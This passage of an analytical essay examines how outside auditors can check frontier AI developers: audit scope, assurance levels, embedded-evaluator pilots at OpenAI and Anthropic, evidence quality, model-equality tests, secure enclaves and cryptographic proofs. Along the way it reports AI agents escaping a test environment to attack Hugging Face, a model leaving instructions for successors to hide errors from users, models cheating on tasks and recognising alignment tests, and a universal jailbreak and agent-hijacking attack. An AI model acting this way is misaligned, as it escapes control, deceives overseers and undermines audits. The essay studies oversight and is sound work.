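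METR's review may be part of the reason for this reversal. Anthropic received METR's full report, of about 100 pages, before the public saw the shorter version. But the company was also watching its own models improve, and its published estimates had already been rising. thezvi noted that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. At the least, METR's review made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying "less than a factor of 2" without explaining how much less.

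Admitting that it has crossed the threshold is supposed to have consequences for Anthropic. The company had planned to have stronger protection against model theft by then, and to monitor all of its internal AI development. Rodriguez reports that in the later filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis and new steps on safety and security.

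In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. That month's lightweight review was done without such access. OpenAI supplied more data when the Hugging Face investigators said theirs was incomplete, and told the reviewers of its monitoring system that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. These are real changes, and some of them would probably not have happened without an outsider asking. But the companies gave up fairly little to make them. None involved holding back a model, and in its reviews of both the February and August reports on automated R&D, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. It is still unknown how a developer would treat a reviewer who concluded that the risk was high.

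## What does a narrow audit miss?

An auditor may find little risk at a developer because there is little, or because the problem is in a part of the company that the auditor never examined. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging a whole company by one part of it, or by a simplified picture of it. An auditor can make this error even if everything they report about that part is true. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways of making such errors, which they consider predictable, partly because it is easy to audit whatever is most visible instead of whatever carries the most risk.

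### Four scope errors

An audit may cover only a developer's best-behaved system. Frontier developers run many models besides their flagship, including research versions and previews for partners. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of an internal test environment, so an audit of the public ChatGPT product could have been thorough and accurate and still missed the problem. Published results may also cover fewer models than the auditor examined. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November to review OpenAI's own safety tests and will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* allow it to publish results only about released models.

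A correct finding can also go out of date when the company changes the system's configuration. Even if the model stays the same, the company may rewrite its standing instructions, relax a filter or connect it to a new tool, and any of these can change what a criminal could do with it. Sometimes the auditor never gets to test the configuration that customers will use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly run tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The institute therefore could not say whether the final safeguards would work. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and want the conclusions to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

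A narrow audit can miss flaws that are dangerous only in combination. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two, and at first thought that the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. Then its team combined them with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. If one auditor had checked the conventional security and another the model's resistance to hijacking, each might have reported only minor findings.

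Finally, an auditor can test the security of the wrong part of a developer's systems. A developer may protect its public service well, with user authentication, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave its training computers or stored *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) more exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen, and think there have probably been other thefts that the public doesn't know about.

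They propose making the company the main unit of analysis and examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Records of how the company used its hardware can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a release checklist is better evidence if the auditor knows who filled it in and what would have happened to that person for failing the model.

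### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits will cover all of that, so Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers which errors an audit could still contain. The levels differ partly in how much of a model auditors can see. With *black-box* access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With *grey-box* access they see some of its inner workings, and with *white-box* access they see everything, including the weights. The last column gives the feasibility estimates from January 2026.

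| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can largely rule out | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system; a few internal documents; the company's statements about training | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Yes |
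| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | Repeating some company tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice, in the areas examined | By early to mid-2026, with investment |
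| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; full records of computing use; all relevant staff | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice access to facilities | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

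The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Even AAL-4 could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The system could still have abilities that take more skill to elicit, and the developer could have another system it never mentioned. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the areas sampled are typical of the rest and that the developer isn't actively deceiving anyone.

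Brundage and colleagues listed two early examples of outsiders checking a company's risk assessment. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as AAL-1. They didn't explicitly grade the other, an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They described AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time, but conceded that some other professions wouldn't consider it thorough enough to call an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

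Cost is unlikely to stop those developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. It is harder to give auditors access to secrets and to find enough people with the skills to use that access.

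METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews, looks closer to AAL-2 in depth. But it covered one risk, and an AAL-2 audit should also cover the company's practices more broadly. Such a review is hard to place on the scale because each level adds both depth and breadth. A team that spent four months with all the records of a single training run would match the depth of AAL-2, but its subject would be narrower than that of AAL-1, which covers at least one whole system.

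### From "employee-like access" to four pilots

That example resembles a current dispute between OpenAI and one of its assessors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, followed on 12 September with a pledge of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. He did not define the phrase in the pledge, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR the next month suggests what it can mean. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they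 would with colleagues.

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. It offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access would depend on its task.

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Limits on scope | Whom it may interview |
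|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed; later, the monitors themselves | First phase covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear |
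| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of trained models capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Selected tests and a handful of models, for six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Set by its work for OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Unclear |

*Reinforcement learning* is the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run, but METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the announcement that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR's published proposal for such assessments, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

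Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. It can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. The pilot does not cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, but Transluce plans to study this next year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

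Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deceptive behaviour, has the most ambitious remit. It is due to send six people to OpenAI for four months to assess these claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. OpenAI's own findings give a reason to examine training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

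OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold it just because it is unflattering. Limits on talking to employees may narrow the audit's scope more. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews show outsiders their blind spots. A casual remark from an engineer is one of the likelier ways for an auditor to learn of an unlisted system.

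OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, before OpenAI fired him and two other safety staff. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors, but noted that OpenAI had presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord's wording is vaguer than the pledge and much easier to satisfy.

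### The dispute with Apollo

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. He added that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence the company's decisions while talks were continuing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

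Much of what Chen and Meinke say is compatible. Chen confirmed that he meant the reinforcement learning run with the most computing power OpenAI has ever used, and even a run that large is only one part of one model's training. They disagree about whether Apollo will start with that run or get nothing else. The published plan partly supports Chen, since Apollo was to work in two stages, starting with training. Apollo had also agreed in November to a scope limited to particular models and periods. But OpenAI had promised material from selected public and unreleased models even for the first stage, so Meinke has grounds for complaint if Apollo gets material from only one model.

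How much the restriction matters depends on which of the four claims Apollo is trying to check. Records of one run could show whether its rewards encouraged subversion, and perhaps whether a monitor would have noticed the reasoning behind it. They can't show whether rewards in an earlier run, or in another model's training, were equally sound. They are even less useful for checking the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that is in logs of what OpenAI's staff and agents did with finished models. California alleges in a lawsuit, according to ITPro, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. If that is roughly right, an assessor would want to examine more than one set of records.

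Assessors may also need training records to interpret a good test result. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports his argument that only someone with access to the training data and logs can establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. If that training took place outside the run the assessor had agreed to examine, even an assessor with excellent access to the run could mistake behaviour trained for the test for the model's usual behaviour.

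Nightingale's researchers concluded in a memo that OpenAI was giving Apollo less access than it had announced, and too little for Apollo to check what it is meant to check. They expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo had earlier said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Still, as of 5 December, neither side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so the offer of further access is untested. OpenAI had also not explained which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. A published list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers, like the one Transluce has promised, would settle more of the argument than more posts from either side.

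Part of the problem is that nobody has agreed what access an evaluator should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. "Employee-like" access is hardly more precise, because employees differ in what they can see. A company can keep such a promise as it interprets it and still leave the evaluator unable to answer the question.

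### When the publicity is wider than the audit

The Apollo dispute became public before there was a report to misread. HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job applicants, already had an audit report when it announced in January 2021 that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It had hired ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its algorithms, but ORCAA had examined only one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for applicants early in their careers.

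Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and wrote in Fast Company that it did not support the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit hadn't covered the features that had drawn most of the criticism, including the analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue was dropping facial analysis, which would explain why the auditor left it out, but an employer reading the announcement would still have had little reason to suspect that the audit covered only one use of the product.

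Engler's criticism holds even if ORCAA made no mistake, since the publicity alone could have given HireVue's customers false assurance. OpenAI has been more open about its pilots than HireVue was about its audit, and it has let the assessors publish their terms. But it has also linked the pilots to the White House accord. If Transluce finds in January that a few tests are well designed, OpenAI could truthfully announce that independent assessors have examined its safety work, and many readers would take this as a verdict on the company.

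### The case for narrow audits

Narrow audits have several advantages. They are possible now, whereas audits at the top two assurance levels may not be, and a developer that had to wait for a complete audit would have none in the meantime. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for particular safety claims, which is a modest and reasonable aim. A narrow scope can also let a small team do one thing very well. CAISI's specialists found a serious attack on ChatGPT Agent by concentrating on that one product, and they might well have missed it if they had also had to review governance records such as OpenAI's board minutes.

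Whether focus beats coverage depends on who chooses the subject. Suppose an auditor has 30 days to examine a developer with four systems. (These numbers are again only illustrative, and assume that the auditor publishes everything.) If the auditor divides the time between all four and detects 30% of the serious problems in each, the audit exposes 30% of them. If the auditor spends the whole month on one system, the chance of detecting a problem there might rise to 80%. The share of all the developer's problems that the audit exposes then depends on how many are in that system:

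| Who picks the system | Share of problems in it | Share exposed | Risk after a clean report, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, knowing where the risk is | 50% | 40% | 13.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Developer, avoiding trouble | 5% | 4% | 19.4% |

The broad audit would leave a risk of 14.9%, and a narrow one can either leave less risk than that or be almost worthless. By this measure, OpenAI's choice of its largest reinforcement learning run is defensible, because a run of that size is likely to involve one of its most capable models. It also helps that METR can set its own priorities within the run. However, OpenAI decides whether an assessor may follow a lead outside the run, which is a weakness.

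Defenders of narrow audits also argue that they aren't misleading as long as the auditor labels them as narrow. Anthropic has begun to do something like this by sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews, those in the middle tier receive more information, and only METR has access close to an employee's. Knowing the tier gives a reader at least some warning about how much a clean result is worth. If Apollo reported that it could not reach a conclusion, that would be a very good label, and much less misleading than a clean finding about a single run.

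A label works better against some scope errors than others. If the report lists the systems and security boundaries the auditor left out, a careful reader can allow for them, provided the developer gave the auditor a complete list. An expiry date, or a condition that cancels the conclusion when the configuration changes, can keep readers from relying on an outdated audit. Neither measure helps with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which CAISI itself at first judged useless to an attacker, because an auditor can't warn readers about a dangerous combination that nobody has thought to test.

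Adding more narrow audits doesn't remove that difficulty. OpenAI's four assessors will look at training, monitoring, safety tests and the inner workings of models, which together seem to make up most of what an alignment audit should cover. However, a behaviour that appears in training may matter only because a safety test misses it and a monitor misreads it, and different teams with different permissions would have to notice each of these things. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor combine the findings. None of the four assessors has that job in the assessments OpenAI has described, and OpenAI's own staff are best placed to do it.

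## How can an auditor check what a developer says?

Suppose again that a developer tells its auditor that it ran its full set of biological-weapons tests on every model it released in the past year. The scope is sensible and the auditor has a list of the models. To check this claim, the auditor needs evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false.

The chief executive's signature is poor evidence of this kind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer released a model untested, and that nine in ten developers who had done so would sign the statement anyway, because they didn't know or wouldn't admit it. The signature lowers the reader's estimate to 18.4%. Now suppose an outside laboratory ran the tests and sends its records straight to the auditor, and that only one in twenty developers with an untested model could get a complete set of records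 past the auditor this way. The estimate falls to 1.2%. (These numbers are illustrative, and assume that a developer that tested everything can always produce the evidence.)

### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence an auditor might use to check the developer's statement, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | A manager signs a statement that staff tested every model | The manager is mistaken or lying |
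| Document supplied by the company | The company hands over its test log | Staff left out entries or wrote them afterwards |
| Interview | The auditor questions the engineers who ran the tests | The engineers know only their own part, or the company has coached them |
| Repetition of the company's test | The auditor reruns some of the tests on the released models | The scores match, but the company first ran the test after the release |
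| Direct observation | The auditor watches staff test the next model | Staff take more care than they did last year |
| Evidence from a source the company does not control | An outside laboratory sends its own records to the auditor | The laboratory saw only some of the models |

Under international auditing standards, auditors of company accounts must obtain written representations from management but cannot rely on them alone. The cheapest AI audits depend heavily on such representations. Brundage and colleagues write that at AAL-1, auditors take them "largely at face value". METR's October review of Anthropic had to rely solely on the company's own report.

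Accountants usually trust a document more than a spoken answer, because people misremember, but this order is only approximate. I would reverse it for AI developers only under one condition.

Interviews can be better evidence than documents if the auditor chooses whom to question. A developer decides which documents to hand over, but an auditor who questions several engineers separately can compare their answers and ask about whatever the documents leave out. If the company picks the interviewees, as OpenAI does for Apollo, a document written at the time of the events may well be better evidence.

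Evidence from outside the company is strongest when it reaches the auditor directly. The auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, went years without getting its bank to confirm balances that turned out not to exist.

Who chooses which tests to repeat also matters. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, of which it has falsified 10, and the auditor has time to repeat 20 tests. If the auditor picks the 20 at random, the chance of including at least one false result is 66%. If only one result is false, the chance is 10%. If the developer picks the tests, the chance is close to zero in either case.

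Direct observation is most useful for problems that leave little trace in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to examine *checkpoints*, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes Apollo's study of checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, while an earlier one did so 40% of the time. An auditor who examined only one of these checkpoints would have a poor idea of how the other behaved.

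Apollo also wants to review how developers respond to warning signs during training. A developer might see alarming reasoning, train the model on nicer-looking reasoning, and repeat this until the model learns to hide the problem. Each correction might look sensible in the records, so an auditor has to examine the whole series.

### PwC and Facebook

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required it to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the world's four largest accounting firms.

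In 2014 and 2015 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, collected data on Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz app also collected data about quiz-takers' friends, so many of the people affected had never taken the quiz. Facebook knew about the transfer by December 2015, but the public did not learn its scale until 2018. PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and still concluded that they were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance.

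PwC tested Facebook's controls, but it measured the programme against a description that Facebook's management had written and attached to the report as an assertion. If that description contained no adequate check on what app developers did with users' data, PwC could find every listed control working and still miss the leak. Outsiders can't tell how much of PwC's evidence came from sources other than Facebook, because the public version of the report is heavily redacted.

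The FTC's next settlement with Facebook, in 2019, included a $5 billion penalty and stricter rules for assessors. Assessors must base their findings on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Such rules would help with weak verification, but an assessor also needs a standard that the company didn't write. The White House accord has the same weakness as PwC's assessment, since the test is whether a developer's controls work as the developer intended.

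### The repair to GPT-5.5

An outsider can often find a flaw without trusting the company, but usually needs its cooperation to confirm a repair. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Transformer reported that the institute's experts took six hours to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method of bypassing the safeguards that works on many requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that the jailbreak worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model used tools. The testers had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the jailbreak automatically.

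OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute, which had provided the evidence of the flaw, could not properly test that version, so the evidence of the fix came from OpenAI and the testers in its campaigns.

OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw. OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, as Transformer acknowledged, so a jailbreak alone might not have been enough for an attacker. But a developer can block the exact method that a tester reported and leave close variants working, so rerunning the old attack and seeing it fail would have been weak evidence of a fix. A better check would have been to give the institute another day or two to look for new attacks on the final version. Until somebody does that, an audit report should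 list the flaw as a finding and attribute the claim that it was fixed to OpenAI.

### When an employee tells the auditor something

Apollo's staff at OpenAI may learn things in conversation that no document contains. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, they can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Infobae reports that Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations.

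This rule is defensible because an engineer may be wrong or may describe a plan that the company dropped. A formal statement gives OpenAI a reason to check the facts before Apollo publishes them. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report that Boise State Public Radio carried, that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally.

When a company attests to an engineer's account, the account becomes the company's own statement, which is weaker evidence. Suppose an OpenAI engineer says a manager told the team to skip a test. If Apollo finds the gap in the test log, it can publish that finding without OpenAI's agreement. But if the manager gave the instruction aloud and somebody filled in the log anyway, Apollo may have no independent proof and would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing allegation against itself.

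Apollo Research's right to disclose a refusal helps, because readers will at least know that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about training can't tell a concealed failure from an engineer's mistake. Apollo would need to disclose at least which of its four claims the statement concerned, and whether the statement would have counted for or against OpenAI.

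### Is it the same model?

Even a well-verified result is of little use to customers if they get a different model from the one tested. In April 2025 Meta announced a very high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where users compare pairs of anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released for download. The announcement called the version experimental, but a reader could easily have missed this. When LMArena ranked the released model, it came 32nd. MINT Research also cites a study that counted 27 private variants Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

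An auditor can look for a substitution by comparing the answers of the two models. Brundage and colleagues include "statistical model signatures" among the methods for AAL-2 without giving a procedure, but a standard statistical test will do:

1. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the audited model many times and saves the answers.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the public service from ordinary customer accounts.
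3. A program calculates how much the two piles of answers differ, for example in which words appear where.
4. The program shuffles the answers to each prompt into two new piles at random and calculates the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times.

If the models are the same, the real piles should differ about as much as the shuffled ones. Chance alone would make the real difference larger than 990 of the 1,000 shuffled differences only about 1% of the time.

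The auditor needs many answers because language models vary their wording. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the other 50%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the difference only about 30% of the time with 100 answers from each model, and about 80% of the time with 400. Using many prompts helps because small differences add up. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this kind of test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the models Meta had released.

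A few thousand short queries cost little, so auditors could repeat the comparison every week. But a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith, because the developer may have compressed the model to save money or added standing instructions. A model altered to behave differently on a few rare prompts would still match unless the auditor happened to use one of those prompts. A developer that recognised the auditor's accounts could also send the auditor's queries to the audited model and everyone else's to a different one.

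### Secure hardware

A developer that sees an evaluator's prompts can train its next model to do well on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never give outsiders their model weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary AI, calls this kind of conflict a "mutual privacy problem", because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

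In August 2026 Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, published a way round the problem. They had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The prompts came from an unused part of AILuminate, a set of safety tests. In outline, such a test works like this:

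1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code that the enclave will run and on who will receive the results.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, a short number that changes if anybody alters the software, and signs it with a secret key. Engineers call this *attestation*.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the code they approved. If it matches, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator the encrypted prompts.
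4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the model on the prompts, and encrypts the answers so that only the agreed recipient can read them.

The enclave can also include fingerprints of the weights and prompts in the signed record. A reader could later confirm that a particular model was given a particular test, without seeing the weights or the prompts. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would also have to run its public service in enclaves and publish matching fingerprints.

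In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers to its prompts. According to MINT Research, Google didn't want to reveal all the code that runs its models, so the designers proposed hiding the sensitive parts and limiting them to functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over the network. An evaluator could then approve code it can't read, because the hidden code would have no way to leak the prompts.

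The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rebuilding the software from openly available parts was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code that nobody outside the company could inspect or restrict in this way. The attestation was meant to show that AVERI didn't need to trust Google, but Google's own services signed and checked it, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of that proof.

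Enclaves are also vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with those keys can forge attestations. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but an auditor worried about deliberate deception would want the enclave in a building the developer doesn't control.

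According to MINT Research's account of the joint technical report, computing slows by less than 5%, a figure based on measurements by the chip maker Nvidia, and most of the expense lies in legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many, and the designers have not yet linked protected chips across several machines. Still, the work was a big advance on a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

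AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not whether Gemini did well on it.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor supplies a prompt, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that prompt. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. Cryptographers call this a *zero-knowledge proof* because it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what it proves.

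It may seem odd that anybody can check a calculation without repeating it, but a simple method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ steps. The auditor can instead choose a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and check whether

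$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about $3n^2$ steps. If $C$ is wrong, it passes each check with probability at most one half, so after 20 checks with different random lists, the chance of missing the error is less than one in a million. For $n = 10{,}000$, all 20 checks together take less than 1% of the work of repeating the multiplication. The auditor has to see the matrices in this example, but zero-knowledge proofs combine similar random checks with commitments so that the auditor can check the result without seeing them.

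Producing a proof takes the developer much more computation than checking it takes the auditor. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a test of 1,000 prompts would take more than ten days on the same equipment, and the most capable models are much larger. Faster methods and hardware will reduce the time, but for now auditors would probably have to limit such proofs to small samples or small models.

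These proofs have other limits. In the basic version, the developer sees the prompts because it runs the model, though an enclave can prevent this. A proof also shows only that the developer used the committed weights for that run. To know that the public service uses the same weights, a customer would need a proof with each answer, or at least a random sample of answers.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

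Even if all these tools worked perfectly, and an auditor could be certain that a particular model gave particular answers to particular prompts, the auditor would still have to decide whether those were the right prompts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that anyone relying on an evaluation assumes that its designers have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think developers often can't justify these assumptions well.

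A test's result can depend considerably on how much effort goes into the test. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. An attestation for the 10-million-token test would have been genuine, but the result would still have understated what an attacker with more money could do.

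People also have to interpret the results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded the tasks on which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Secure hardware would have attested to the runs whether or not the model cheated.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when given signs that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It answered almost every question correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, that the model had identified the task as a possible test of its alignment. OpenAI presents this as a reason for caution about an otherwise reassuring result. A cryptographic proof could confirm every answer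 without showing what the model would have done if it had not identified a possible test.

A proof about one model also can't show that the developer has no others. To check for other models, an auditor has to account for the company's computing power and ask what any unexplained part was used for. At the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and would also reward whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing. Even their most technical audit would therefore depend partly on someone at the company being willing to talk.

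## What changes when an audit is announced in advance?

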